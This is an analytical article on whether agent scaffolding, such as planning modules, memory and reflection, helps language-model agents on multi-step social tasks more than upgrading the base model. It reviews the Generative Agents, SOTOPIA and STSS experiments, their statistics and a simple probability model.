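# The Capability-Threshold Argument for Agent Scaffolding in Multi-Step Social Tasks

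## Base models, scaffolds and social tasks

The capability-threshold argument is that once a language model is competent enough, changing the software around it improves an AI agent more than switching to a stronger model. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2024) suggested this in *Towards Objectively Benchmarking Social Intelligence for Language Agents at Action Level* after an experiment in a simulated town. Adding a planning step made a weaker model outperform a stronger one on social tasks, such as getting people to come to a party.

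A language model takes in text and generates more text. Other software has to keep a record of past conversations, send emails or look at a calendar. *Base model* here means the trained model alone, with fixed weights (the numbers that training sets). Elsewhere the phrase often means a model that developers have not yet tuned to follow instructions. The *scaffold* is the software that turns the base model into an agent: prompts, control loop, memory, tools and planning steps. Researchers also call it a harness or an agent architecture. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness.

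### The agent loop

Most scaffolds run a loop. The scaffold prompts the model with the task and the current situation, and the model writes some reasoning and names an action. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the next prompt as an observation, and calls the model again. Interleaving written reasoning with actions goes back to *ReAct* (2022), whose tests included question answering with Wikipedia lookups, a non-social task. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* that conversation fits the same loop, with an utterance as the action and the other party's reply as the observation.

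Suppose an agent has to arrange a meeting between Ana, Ben and Chloe. It reads their calendars through a tool, reasons that Chloe has the least free time, and messages her first. She can only do Thursday after three. The agent proposes Thursday at three to the other two, but Ben is travelling until four, so the agent has to check a new time with Chloe and Ana before it books a room. Memory keeps Chloe's constraint available while the agent deals with Ben. A *planning module* is a part of the scaffold that makes the model write a plan or reminders for its later steps. One reminder could be to state the day, time and room in every message. Reflection is a periodic step in which the model draws general conclusions from its records, for instance that Ben never replies before noon.

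### Three ways to raise the score

A developer who wants more of these meetings to happen has three options: replace the base model with a better one, train the same model further on examples of meetings that went well, or change the scaffold and leave the weights alone.

Further training counts as a change of model under the definitions used here, but this is easy to miss because the model keeps its name and size while its weights change. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on conversations by the much stronger GPT-4 and then on its own best-rated conversations. The model's average goal score on social role-play tasks rose from 5.07 to 7.62 out of 10, level with GPT-4. The prompt format was the same for every model, so the improvement came from the training, not the scaffold. An experiment that fine-tunes a model and adds a planning step at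 the same time cannot show which of the two helped.

### The generative-agents architecture

The 2024 experiment reused the scaffold from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which populated a small simulated town, Smallville, with 25 characters, all running on GPT-3.5-turbo. Each character starts from a one-paragraph description. The scaffold then keeps a *memory stream*, a time-stamped list in plain English of what the character has done and perceived.

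The list soon outgrows any prompt, so the scaffold has to choose what the model gets to read. It gives every record a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for each game hour since the scaffold last retrieved the record. The model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the record is created (cleaning a room gets a 2, asking out a crush gets an 8). Relevance measures how close the record is in meaning to the present situation, using the cosine similarity of numerical representations of the two texts. The scaffold rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1, weights them equally, and puts the top-scoring records into the prompt.

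Reflection starts when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day. The scaffold gives the model the latest 100 records and prompts it for three high-level questions they could answer. It then retrieves material on each question, prompts the model for conclusions and the records that support them, and stores the conclusions in the stream. Reflection changed how one agent, a student named Klaus, answered when asked whom he would like to spend an hour with. With only raw observations, he picked Wolfgang, the dorm neighbour he ran into most often, but with reflections he picked Maria, who shares his interest in research.

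If the scaffold only prompts the model for what Klaus would do at each moment, Klaus eats lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00. To prevent this, the scaffold has the model plan the day in five to eight blocks, then break the blocks into hours, then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. At each time step, the scaffold records what the character perceives and prompts the model to decide whether the character should carry on or react. If the character reacts, the model replans the rest of the day. If the reaction involves another character, the model writes their conversation line by line, using each speaker's memories of the other.

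Park and colleagues tested what each part of the scaffold contributed by removing parts while keeping the same model. One hundred human evaluators ranked interview answers by believability, and the researchers converted the rankings into chess-style ratings. Agents with no access to the memory stream rated 21.21. Adding observations raised the rating to 25.64, then adding plans raised it to 26.88 and adding reflections to 29.89. Crowdworkers who wrote answers in character rated 22.95. Changing the scaffold alone had a large effect, but the study measured believability in interviews, which is quite different from getting things done with other people.

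The researchers gave one character, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, and over two game days the news reached twelve others. The invitations spread well enough, but only five of the twelve came. Of the seven who stayed away, three cited conflicts, and four expressed interest when asked but had made no plan to go.

Park and colleagues expected memory, planning and reflection to remain basic to such agents as models improved. They also expected the agents to inherit any flaw in the underlying model. Much of the later disagreement is about which of these expectations matters more.

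### What makes a task social

A *social task* is one whose success depends on what other agents or people understand, agree to and do. By contrast, an agent succeeds on SWE-bench, a standard coding benchmark, when its patch makes a project's hidden tests pass, which doesn't require anyone's agreement.

Organising an activity takes several steps, and each can fail separately. The agent must find the right people, which depends on where it goes and when. It must tell them what they need to know and often negotiate a time or place. The others must then act on the agreement, which the agent cannot directly control. Wang, Dai and colleagues describe how a character called Wolfgang got several others to agree to exercise with him in the park at 6:00 the next morning. Most of them did not wake until 7:00, so anyone judging only the conversation would have mistaken the attempt for a success.

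Failures compound in tasks with many steps. If each of four independent steps has a 90% chance of success, the whole task succeeds about 66% of the time. Real steps are not independent, but this compounding may explain why a modest scaffold change could matter a great deal on such tasks, provided it fixes the step that usually fails. For example, reminding an agent to state the time of an event would not help if guests usually miss it because they oversleep.

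The other participants also complicate measurement because they usually run on language models themselves. In one role-play from *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), two characters had to find a mutual friend. The character played by GPT-4 kept asking, but the one played by Llama-2 kept failing to answer, and neither achieved the goal. A fair comparison of two agents therefore requires the same partners for both.

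### SOTOPIA

Much of the evidence on social tasks comes from SOTOPIA, an environment built by Zhou and colleagues. Two agents play characters in a shared scene, each with a goal the other can't see. In one example, a seller is asking $100 for an antique chair. The buyer's goal is to get it for $80, and the seller's is to sell it for $90. On its turn, an agent can speak, make a gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave. An episode ends when an agent leaves or after 20 turns. The original set has 90 scenarios with five pairs of characters each, for a total of 450 tasks.

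A judge then scores each agent on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Range |
|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 |
| Knowledge gained | 0 to 10 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 |
| Keeping secrets | −10 to 0 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 |

The overall score is the plain average of the scales. Two scales have a maximum of 0 and two have a maximum of 5, so a perfect overall score is only about 5.7, and 3.9 is better than it looks. Most of the comparisons relevant here use goal completion.

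Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and checked its scores against those of human annotators on 200 episodes. For agents played by models, the correlation was 0.71 for goal scores and 0.22 for keeping secrets. When GPT-4 disagreed with the human average, it more often gave a higher score than a lower one.

*SOTOPIA-Hard* is the difficult subset. Zhou and colleagues picked the 20 tasks that looked hardest for GPT-4 and had people play them as well. Humans averaged 6.15 on goal completion with each other, while GPT-4 averaged 4.85 with human partners. Some of the difference came from GPT-4's poor bargaining. With a target price of $454, GPT-4 sometimes opened at $454, which left it no room to negotiate, while a human buyer opened at $400. Later papers describe the hard set differently. Wang, Yu and colleagues used 14 hard scenarios, and *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical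 Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) counts 70 hard tasks, which is what 14 scenarios with five character pairs each would give. Scores are also higher now, and the lowest goal average that Chen and colleagues report on SOTOPIA-Hard is 7.92. Their conversation partners differ from those of 2023, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the scale now has much less room to show improvement.

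### Goal ratings and verified outcomes

SOTOPIA's goal score is a *goal rating*, meaning a score, usually from a judge model, for how well a conversation met a speaker's goal. In *AgentSense*, Mou, Liang and colleagues (2024) extend this to larger groups whose members have several goals each. To judge whether an agent achieved its goals, they collect opinions about the conversation from the agent itself, the other participants and outside models. They rely mainly on the outside models, because an agent may overrate its own performance.

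A *verified outcome* is a result that a rule checks against what the participants did or agreed, such as whether five guests were at the café at the right hour.

Ratings can overstate an agent's success. On the hard tasks in *SOTOPIA-π*, GPT-4 rated the trained Mistral model almost as high as itself (5.71 against 5.89), but human judges found a larger gap (4.29 against 5.25). Training towards a judge's ratings had partly taught the model to score well with that judge. Even without such training, high ratings can hide failures. Across thirteen models, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* that 36% of conversations with a goal rating of at least 8 failed a stricter check of the plan the two sides recorded. Verified outcomes also miss things, since a guest who comes to the party resentfully counts the same as one who is glad to be there.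 But they are better evidence of whether an agent can get something done with other people.

### Scaffold gain and model gain

S(m, s) is the score of model m in scaffold s. The *scaffold gain* is the change in S when the scaffold changes and the model stays the same. The *model gain* is the change in S when the model changes and the scaffold stays the same. The *interaction effect* is the difference in scaffold gain between two models.

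Chen and colleagues tested two models on SOTOPIA-Hard, first in ordinary conversation with reasoning before each reply, and then in a scaffold that presents the conversation as a series of tool calls and keeps the model's earlier reasoning available to it. They scored the models with goal ratings.

| | Ordinary conversation | Tool-call scaffold | Scaffold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 8.09 | 8.41 | 0.32 |
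| Qwen3.8-Flash | 8.19 | 8.66 | 0.47 |
| Model gain, DeepSeek to Qwen | 0.10 | 0.25 | |

The interaction effect of 0.15 deserves little weight because two of the four scores had standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.13 across three repeats. The scaffold gains exceed the model gains, but the models come from competing developers, and neither is an upgrade of the other. An actual upgrade can produce a much larger gain. Zhou and colleagues found that average goal ratings rose from 6.45 with GPT-3.5 to 7.62 with GPT-4, using the same simple prompt. That 1.17 gain comes from different tasks in a different year, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.47. A proper comparison would test a scaffold change and a model upgrade in the same experiment.

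Testing for a capability threshold also requires repeated runs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) covers customer-service dialogues, a social setting with a simulated customer. Switching only the scaffold changed GPT-4o's success rate by 0.267, but this result is not decisive because there were only 15 tasks and rerunning another model in an unchanged scaffold changed its score by 0.133. One scaffold is also not enough to judge a model by, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing the same models in several. In coding, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) makes the general point that a leaderboard score reflects the combination of a model and its scaffold.

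The *capability threshold* would be the level of model competence above which the gain from a scaffold exceeds the gain from a model upgrade. To find one, researchers would have to compare the two gains at several levels of competence, since a single case of a weaker model overtaking a stronger one does not locate a threshold. Wang, Dai and colleagues think such a level probably exists, and that beyond it, improving the architecture may help more than upgrading the model. The opposing view is that the base model still determines most of the result, whatever the scaffold. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, found this for coding agents, whose tasks do not require another party's agreement.

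## The 2024 experiment behind the claim

The Valentine's party that Park and colleagues simulated was a single demonstration, with no way to judge whether five guests was a good turnout. Wang and colleagues turned events like it into a benchmark, Social Tasks in Sandbox Simulation (STSS). They wrote thirty tasks for characters in the same town, gave each type of task a scoring rule, and ran the tasks with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each with and without an added planning module. They also tested four models on conversations alone. The paper, *Towards Objectively Benchmarking Social Intelligence of Language Agents at the Action Level*, came out in April 2024 and again in a conference volume that August. The numbers below are from the April version.

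### Thirty tasks, scored by what characters do

At the start of each simulation, one character receives a task. Another 10 to 12 characters go about their day knowing nothing of it.

| Type | Tasks | What the character has to arrange | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public activity | 10 | A party or lecture at a fixed time and place | Guests who come, divided by guests expected (half the other characters) |
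| Appointment | 5 | A meeting with a particular person, at a time and place the two agree on | 1 if both turn up and do what they planned, 0.5 if only the place is wrong, otherwise 0 |
| Inviting companions | 5 | An outing to a fixed place, at a time the group agrees on | Companions who come, divided by companions expected (a third of the other characters) |
| Online activity | 5 | A workshop or game at a fixed time, with no place | Participants, divided by participants expected (half the other characters) |
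| Asking for help | 5 | A two-step errand for someone else to do | 1 for both steps in order, 0.5 for part of the errand, otherwise 0 |

In one of the help tasks, Wolfgang has an exam coming up and needs a friend to borrow books from the library and bring them to his dormitory. Attendance scores are capped at 1, so extra guests don't raise them. A keyword filter excludes characters who just happen to walk past the café at seven.

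These verified outcomes are expensive to collect. Running one agent through all thirty tasks cost about $300 at 2023 prices, so Wang and colleagues built a companion set that cost about $7.50 per agent. They ran many simulations, froze them at points where the character with the task was about to talk to someone, and kept 325 of these scenes, with both characters' memories. The model under test then plays the character with the task for up to eight rounds of conversation.

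A conversation succeeds only if it meets every condition for its task type. For a party, the character has to invite the listener, give the place and give the time. If the character leaves out the time, the conversation fails, although a second measure gives it two-thirds credit. GPT-3.5 checks the conditions. In a further test, the listener, which also runs on GPT-3.5, summarises the conversation, and the checker looks for the same facts in the summary. A rambling invitation that includes the time can still fail this test if the summary omits it.

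### The planning module

Both versions of the agent are given the task. In the plain version, Wang and colleagues write it into the character's description, which the generative-agents scaffold already includes in its prompts for planning and conversation. They write that Isabella wants to hold a party at Hobbs Cafe at 19:00 on 14 February and hopes for a specific number of guests.

The module, which they call target-driven planning, adds three prompts:

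1. The first has the model break the task into a few subgoals. The answer, three to five sentences long, is the *general plan*.
2. The second has it write what the character should keep in mind when scheduling the day, in one or two sentences. This is the *plan reminder*.
3. The third has it write a checklist of fewer than five items for talking to other people. This is the *conversation reminder*.

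The scaffold inserts the plan reminder when the character plans a new day. It inserts the general plan and the conversation reminder whenever the character has to speak. It repeats the task description in both places. Wang and colleagues meant this as a simple baseline and left out more advanced techniques such as ReAct.

Isabella's general plan covers the menu, decorations, music, invitations and promotion on social media. Much of that is irrelevant to a score that only counts guests. The useful part was the conversation reminder's instruction to "clearly state the date, time, and location of the party". Without the module, she told a character called Tom, "I'm planning a Valentine's Day party at the cafe tomorrow." With it, she invited him to "Hobbs Cafe tomorrow at 7pm" and suggested that he bring friends. Tom can accept either invitation, but the first doesn't give him an hour to put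 in his schedule.

### What the module changed

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and two open models with 13 billion parameters each, Llama 2 and Baichuan 2, on the conversations. The table gives the share of the 325 conversations that GPT-3.5 judged successful, first from the conversation itself and then from the listener's summary.

| Model | Conversation, plain | With module | Scaffold gain | Summary, plain | With module | Scaffold gain |
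|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.212 | 0.502 | 0.290 | 0.167 | 0.305 | 0.138 |
| Baichuan 2 | 0.437 | 0.662 | 0.225 | 0.231 | 0.403 | 0.172 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.372 | 0.751 | 0.379 | 0.243 | 0.570 | 0.327 |
| GPT-4 | 0.615 | 0.812 | 0.197 | 0.486 | 0.723 | 0.237 |

With the module, GPT-3.5 beat plain GPT-4 by a wide margin, and Baichuan 2 beat it narrowly. In the summaries, Baichuan 2 fell behind plain GPT-4 (0.403 against 0.486), while GPT-3.5 stayed ahead.

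Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took part in the full simulation, so these are the two models for which both kinds of score exist:

| | Conversation | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, plain | 0.372 | 0.324 |
| GPT-3.5, with module | 0.751 | 0.431 |
| GPT-4, plain | 0.615 | 0.399 |
| GPT-4, with module | 0.812 | 0.550 |
| Scaffold gain on GPT-3.5 | 0.379 | 0.107 |
| Scaffold gain on GPT-4 | 0.197 | 0.151 |
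| Model gain without the module | 0.243 | 0.075 |
| Model gain with the module | 0.061 | 0.119 |
| Interaction effect (GPT-4 minus GPT-3.5) | −0.182 | +0.044 |

Adding the module to plain GPT-3.5 improved results more than switching to GPT-4 did, by 0.379 versus 0.243 in conversation and 0.107 versus 0.075 in the simulation. With the module already in place, switching to GPT-4 added only 0.061 in conversation but 0.119 in the simulation, which is more than the module added to GPT-3.5 there.

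Based on results like these, Wang and colleagues suggested that above some threshold of model capability, "the agent architecture may be the more noteworthy part for further improvement". The sentence contains two hedges, "suggests" and "may", and doesn't specify where the threshold lies.

The module helped GPT-4 less than it helped GPT-3.5 in conversation, but more in the simulation. The conversation result is partly a ceiling effect. Plain GPT-4 already succeeded in 61.5% of conversations, so it could gain at most 38.5 percentage points, which is about what GPT-3.5 gained. The module's effects are closer when measured by the share of failures it removed, which was 60% for GPT-3.5 and 51% for GPT-4. The simulation had no such ceiling, since the best agent scored only 0.550.

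### Does a threshold show in the data?

Llama 2, the weakest of the four models, gained 0.290 in conversation from the module, more than Baichuan 2 or GPT-4 did. This is not what we would expect if scaffolding helped only above some level of competence, since weak models should then gain little. With the module, Llama 2 also beat both GPT-3.5 and Baichuan 2 without it, so adding the module improved its score more than a modest model upgrade would have.

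Llama 2 with the module still fell short of plain GPT-4, while the two models above it surpassed it. Wang and colleagues may have had this difference in mind. But a threshold isn't needed to explain why Llama 2 didn't catch up, since it started 0.403 behind GPT-4, a bigger gap than the module closed for any model.

The summary scores support the argument better, since the two 13-billion-parameter models gained 0.138 and 0.172, clearly less than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Perhaps a model has to be fairly good already to turn a reminder into an invitation that the listener takes in. But Baichuan 2 and GPT-3.5 started almost level on this measure, at 0.231 and 0.243, and GPT-3.5 then gained nearly twice as much. Competence as measured by the plain scores therefore doesn't explain the difference between them. Wang and colleagues guess that Baichuan 2 plans better and GPT-3.5 writes better English.

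The setup also differed between the models. Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 were unstable on the full instructions, so Wang and colleagues gave them a simpler prompt and ran every conversation to the round limit. The GPT models could end a conversation early. A longer conversation gives a speaker more chances to mention the time, which may be why plain Baichuan 2 beat plain GPT-3.5. The difference in setup also makes any ranking of the four models by competence unreliable.

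The simulation does require a minimum level of model capability. Wang and colleagues left out both 13-billion-parameter models because neither could follow instructions reliably enough for the scaffold. This is a minimum for running the agent at all, not a level above which scaffolding beats a model upgrade. It probably also depends on the scaffold. In *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city travel and so not a social task in the sense used here, agents on models with around 7 billion parameters struggled to write their reflections and a consistent daily plan in a single step. *GATSim* split the work into smaller steps, which would lower the minimum without changing the model.

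The experiment included no model stronger than GPT-4. It therefore shows how much the module improved GPT-4's results, but not how much a stronger model would have improved them. The two gains can't be compared at the capability level where, according to the argument, architecture should help more than a better model. In the simulation, the comparison is possible only from GPT-3.5, and one starting point is not enough to locate a threshold.

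### GPT-3.5's other jobs

Switching the model to GPT-4 changed only part of the agent. GPT-4 wrote the character's daily plans and its side of each conversation. GPT-3.5 still handled the low-level simulation and ran all the background characters.

This probably reduced the measured gain from the better model. If GPT-4 would have been better at turning "hold the party" into being at the right place at the right hour, the experiment could not have shown it. A better host also can't do much about guests who agree to come and then don't follow through. These guests limited the module's gain too, but the setup also excluded part of the model upgrade's possible effect.

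Stronger background characters might have helped less than expected, though. In *A Visualized Framework for Event Cooperation with Generative Agents*, Tian, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran eight events, including a family party and a writing workshop, on an extended version of the generative-agents scaffold, with GPT-4o as the simulation's model. When every participant knew about the event from the start, the average score was 7.44 out of 10. When only the host knew and had to invite the others, it fell to 5.08, and the score for characters fulfilling their roles fell from 7.04 to 3.21. GPT-4o mini gave these scores, and the study didn't compare scaffolds. But getting characters to an event by invitation was still hard when all of them ran on GPT-4o rather than GPT-3.5.

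GPT-3.5 also graded the conversations, including its own. Judge models tend to favour text they wrote themselves. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports this bias even when the judge has to apply explicit criteria, though its tests were non-social, such as coding and health questions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical answers, hiding the author's identity removed only about eight percent of the bias.

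If GPT-3.5 was lenient with itself, both of its conversation scores are too high relative to GPT-4's, and the model gain is too small. The scaffold gain is less likely to be distorted, because GPT-3.5 would have been lenient both with and without the module. It is unclear how large the bias could be, but whether an invitation mentions seven o'clock is a fairly plain question of fact, which leaves less room for favouritism than a rating out of ten. The simulation was scored without a judge model, and there too GPT-3.5 with the module scored slightly higher than plain GPT-4.

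### What the module gets credit for

The conversation test checks whether the speaker gave the time and place, and the module leads the model to write itself a reminder to give both, so we should expect the score to go up.

This is legitimate, because the three prompts are general, the model identified the time as important without being told, and guests need to know it. But the conversation score measures almost exactly what the module supplies, so it is a favorable test of the module. In the simulation, where guests also have to turn up, the gain on GPT-3.5 drops from 0.379 to 0.107.

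The scores by type of task show where that 0.107 came from:

| | Public activity | Appointment | Inviting companions | Online activity | Asking for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, plain | 0.338 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.571 | 0.400 |
| GPT-3.5, with module | 0.608 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.471 | 0.600 |
| GPT-4, plain | 0.590 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.614 | 0.600 |
| GPT-4, with module | 0.759 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.686 | 0.500 |

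Public activities, where the time and place are fixed and the host mostly has to pass the details on, account for 0.090 of the overall change. The changes on the other four types nearly cancel out, and GPT-3.5 got worse at two of them.

GPT-4's gain looks different because the largest part, 0.067 of the 0.151, came from appointments, where reciting details is no use because the two characters have to negotiate them. Plain GPT-4 had scored zero on all five. It had also started only 78% as many conversations as the tasks called for, and the module raised this to 86%. For GPT-3.5 the figure fell from 89% to 87%. So the module may have helped GPT-4 partly by getting it to talk to more people. This wouldn't show up in the conversation test, since each of its scenes starts with the two characters already face to face. That would explain why the interaction effect changes sign between the two settings,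 but the explanation rests on very few tasks, since going from 0 to 0.4 on five appointments takes only two successes.

Repetition alone may also explain part of the module's effect. With the module on, the task description appears in the prompt a second time, closer to where the model answers. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested giving models the whole prompt twice. Accuracy rose in 47 of 70 comparisons and fell in none, though the benchmarks were not social tasks. Repetition probably helps because these models read from left to right, so they process the early words of a prompt without knowing the later ones. When they reach the second copy, they have already read the whole prompt. *GATSim* likewise reports that it was useful to repeat critical instructions and to put easily forgotten ones at the end.

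Wang and colleagues didn't test a version that adds the second copy of the task description but leaves out the plan and reminders. If that version did nearly as well as the full scaffold, the gain would still come from scaffolding, but it would have little to do with planning.

### How much could be chance

Wang and colleagues ran each simulation only once because of the cost, and they warn that the scores could fluctuate at random. Chance meetings in the simulated town could easily affect the scores, since Isabella can only invite the people she happens to meet.

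They report averages without the spread across tasks, so the size of the error has to be estimated. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For a difference between two averages, one squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the square root. Suppose the task scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, which is plausible for scores between 0 and 1 that often land at the ends:

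standard error of one average = 0.4 / √30 ≈ 0.073

standard error of a difference = √(0.073² + 0.073²) ≈ 0.10

Researchers usually take a difference seriously only if it is at least about twice its standard error. The module's gain is about one standard error for GPT-3.5 and one and a half for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 with the module leads plain GPT-4 by 0.032, a third of a standard error. Across thirty tasks, that is 0.96 points, so a single task going the other way would have erased the lead. The interaction effect of 0.044 is a difference between two differences and has a standard error of about 0.15, so it could easily be zero or negative.

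This is somewhat too pessimistic, because all four agents faced the same thirty tasks. If tasks that are hard for one agent tend to be hard for the others, comparing the agents task by task removes some of the noise. With a correlation of 0.5 between the agents' scores, the standard error of a difference falls to 0.073, and GPT-4's gain just passes the threshold. Averaged over both models, the module's gain is 0.129, with a standard error of about 0.05. So the module probably did help in the simulation, but it is unclear whether it helped more than switching to GPT-4 would have.

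The conversation results are firmer. With 325 conversations, the standard error of a difference is roughly 0.036, and GPT-3.5's gain of 0.379 is more than ten times that. But the conversations come from only thirty tasks, and those about the same party are likely to succeed or fail together. Miller found that allowing for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. If it also tripled here, GPT-3.5's gain would still be distinguishable from chance, but its lead of 0.136 over plain GPT-4 and the interaction effect of −0.182 would not. Baichuan 2's lead of 0.047 over plain GPT-4 could be due to chance even without the correction.

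Repeating every simulation six times for all four agents would have cost about $7,200. It is too late to do so with the same models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists shutdown dates of September 2024 for the version of GPT-3.5 used in the experiment and October 2026 for the version of GPT-4.

### What survives

On these tasks, adding a cheap planning module can help more than upgrading from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The conversation scores support this fairly well, and the simulation is consistent with it. The module adds only three short prompts and some extra text in later ones, while OpenAI's listed price for input text was twenty times higher for the first GPT-4 than for this version of GPT-3.5. For someone building a party-planning agent in 2023, the module was the obvious thing to try first.

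The module targeted GPT-3.5's tendency to leave out details its listeners needed. The experiment tested no model more capable than GPT-4, so it can't show how much the module would help a model that already gives the time and place unprompted.

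## The case that architecture takes over above a threshold

Wang and colleagues gave the capability threshold one sentence and didn't argue for it. The best case one can build on their behalf has three premises:

1. A scaffold only helps a model that can follow it. A model that ignores its reminders or garbles its plan gains nothing from having them.
2. Once a model can follow a scaffold, its remaining failures on multi-step tasks are mostly omissions and poor sequencing. It knows how to invite someone to a party, but it forgets to mention the time, or it books the room before checking who is free.
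3. A planning module repairs these failures directly, by putting the missing item in front of the model when the model needs it. A stronger model is better on average at everything, which may or may not include remembering the time.

If all of this is true, agents need a better model until they are competent, and then a better scaffold. But each premise needs its own evidence, and researchers have mostly tested whether scaffolds need competent models. There is much less evidence on which failures remain once the model is competent, or on whether a stronger model would make them too.

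### A simple model of the choice

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a task has k steps, all of which have to succeed, and each succeeds with probability c regardless of the others:

success = c^k

A planner improves one step. It closes a fraction f of the gap between c and certainty, so that step now succeeds with probability c + f(1 − c), and the other k − 1 steps stay as they were:

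planner's gain = c^(k−1) × f × (1 − c)

An upgrade to a better model improves every step a little, closing a fraction g of each gap. Success becomes (c + g(1 − c))^k. When g is small, this is an increase of about:

upgrade's gain ≈ k × c^(k−1) × g × (1 − c)

When we compare the planner with the upgrade, most of the terms cancel, and the planner helps more if f is greater than k × g. This means the planner has to improve its one step more than k times as much as the upgrade improves each step.

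If c = 0.6, a planner that nearly fixes its step (f = 0.8) raises that step to 0.92, while a modest upgrade (g = 0.2) raises every step to 0.68.

| | 3 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.216 | 0.0060 |
| Planner repairs one step | 0.331 | 0.0093 |
| Upgrade | 0.314 | 0.0211 |
| Planner repairs three steps | 0.779 | 0.0218 |

The planner does slightly better than the upgrade on the short task. On the long task, the upgrade does more than twice as well as the planner, which has to repair three steps to match it.

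Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to work out how long a task a model can finish with a given chance of success, s:

length = ln(s) / ln(c)

A model that gets 98% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of about 34 steps, and one that gets 99% right has the same chance on a task of about 69. The one-point improvement doubles the length of task the model can finish at those odds, though it looks trivial on a benchmark of short tasks. A planner that repairs a single step can't produce the same increase.

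There is no threshold so far, but one appears if f depends on the model. In the three-step example, the planner has to close about 68% of the gap to match the upgrade (the rule of thumb gives 60% because it slightly underestimates the upgrade's benefit). A model that mostly ignores its reminders might have an f of 0.1, in which case the upgrade helps much more. As models get better at following plans, f rises, and once it passes 0.68 the planner helps more than the upgrade.

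The exact formula also contains a threshold that the approximation hides. With f at 0.8 and g at 0.2 on the three-step task, the upgrade scores higher at c = 0.3 (0.085 against 0.077), and the planner scores higher at c = 0.5 (0.225 against 0.216). The switch comes at about c = 0.40. Below that, the upgrade does better because every step is weak and improvements to all of them compound, while the planner repairs only one.

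The planner's gain peaks at c = (k − 1)/k and then shrinks. For three steps, the peak is at c = 0.67, where the planner adds 0.119. At c = 0.9 it adds only 0.065, because fewer errors remain for it to repair. But the gain from upgrading the model shrinks in much the same way, to 0.050 at c = 0.9. A shrinking gain from scaffolding therefore does not by itself show that upgrading the model has become the better choice.

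The argument holds that failures concentrate in particular steps, so assuming equal steps understates its case. Suppose nine of ten steps succeed 95% of the time and the tenth, telling guests when to come, succeeds 30% of the time. The whole task then succeeds 18.9% of the time. The upgrade raises that rate to 30.5%, while a planner that repairs the weak step raises it to 54.2%. Roughly, the planner wins if its step accounts for more than g/f of the total odds of failure, where a step's odds of failure are (1 − c)/c. With these values of f and g, the threshold is 25%. The weak step accounts for 83% of the total here, whereas each of ten equal steps would account for 10%. So a planner can beat an upgrade even on a long task if one step causes most of the failures and the planner addresses that step.

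The model leaves out a good deal, including that steps affect one another and that people can repair each other's mistakes. If Isabella forgets to give the time, for example, Tom can ask. The model also assumes that an upgrade closes the same fraction of every gap, but the argument's last premise is that upgrades may leave some gaps almost unchanged.

### Chain-of-thought prompting and the minimum of competence

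The best-known evidence that a scaffold needs a capable model comes from arithmetic, a non-social task. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models eight solved problems as examples. In standard prompting, each example had a question and an answer. Chain-of-thought prompting added the reasoning in between, which led the model to write out its own reasoning before it answered. The weights stayed the same, so any change in score came from the scaffold.

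These are the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, for three sizes of Google's PaLM model. The last column gives the gain from moving to the next size with the standard prompt.

| Parameters | Standard | Chain of thought | Scaffold gain | Model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 | 4.7 |
| 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | 20.3 | 8.3 |
| 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | 39.0 | |

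The smallest PaLM model benefited from an increase in size but not from chain of thought. With chain of thought, the middle model, at 62 billion parameters, beat the 540-billion model without it, gaining more than twice as much as it would have from the increase in size. This is a capability threshold in the full sense, because both gains were measured at two levels of competence, and it is much clearer than anything in the simulated town. Three small versions of GPT-3 also lost between 1.6 and 1.9 points with chain of thought, while the largest gained 31.3. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense.

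They also ran the kind of control that is missing for the planning module. The model did about as well as with the standard prompt when it wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning before answering, and it did no better when the reasoning came after the answer. So the content of the reasoning mattered, not just the extra text.

The threshold depends on the test, however. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, chain of thought lowered the 62-billion-parameter model's score by 1.5 points, while switching to the bigger model would have raised it by 21.2. On a third set, MAWPS, the two gains were nearly equal, at 18.5 and 17.4 points. A model can be above the threshold for one kind of arithmetic problem and below it for another, so we shouldn't expect a single threshold for something as varied as social tasks.

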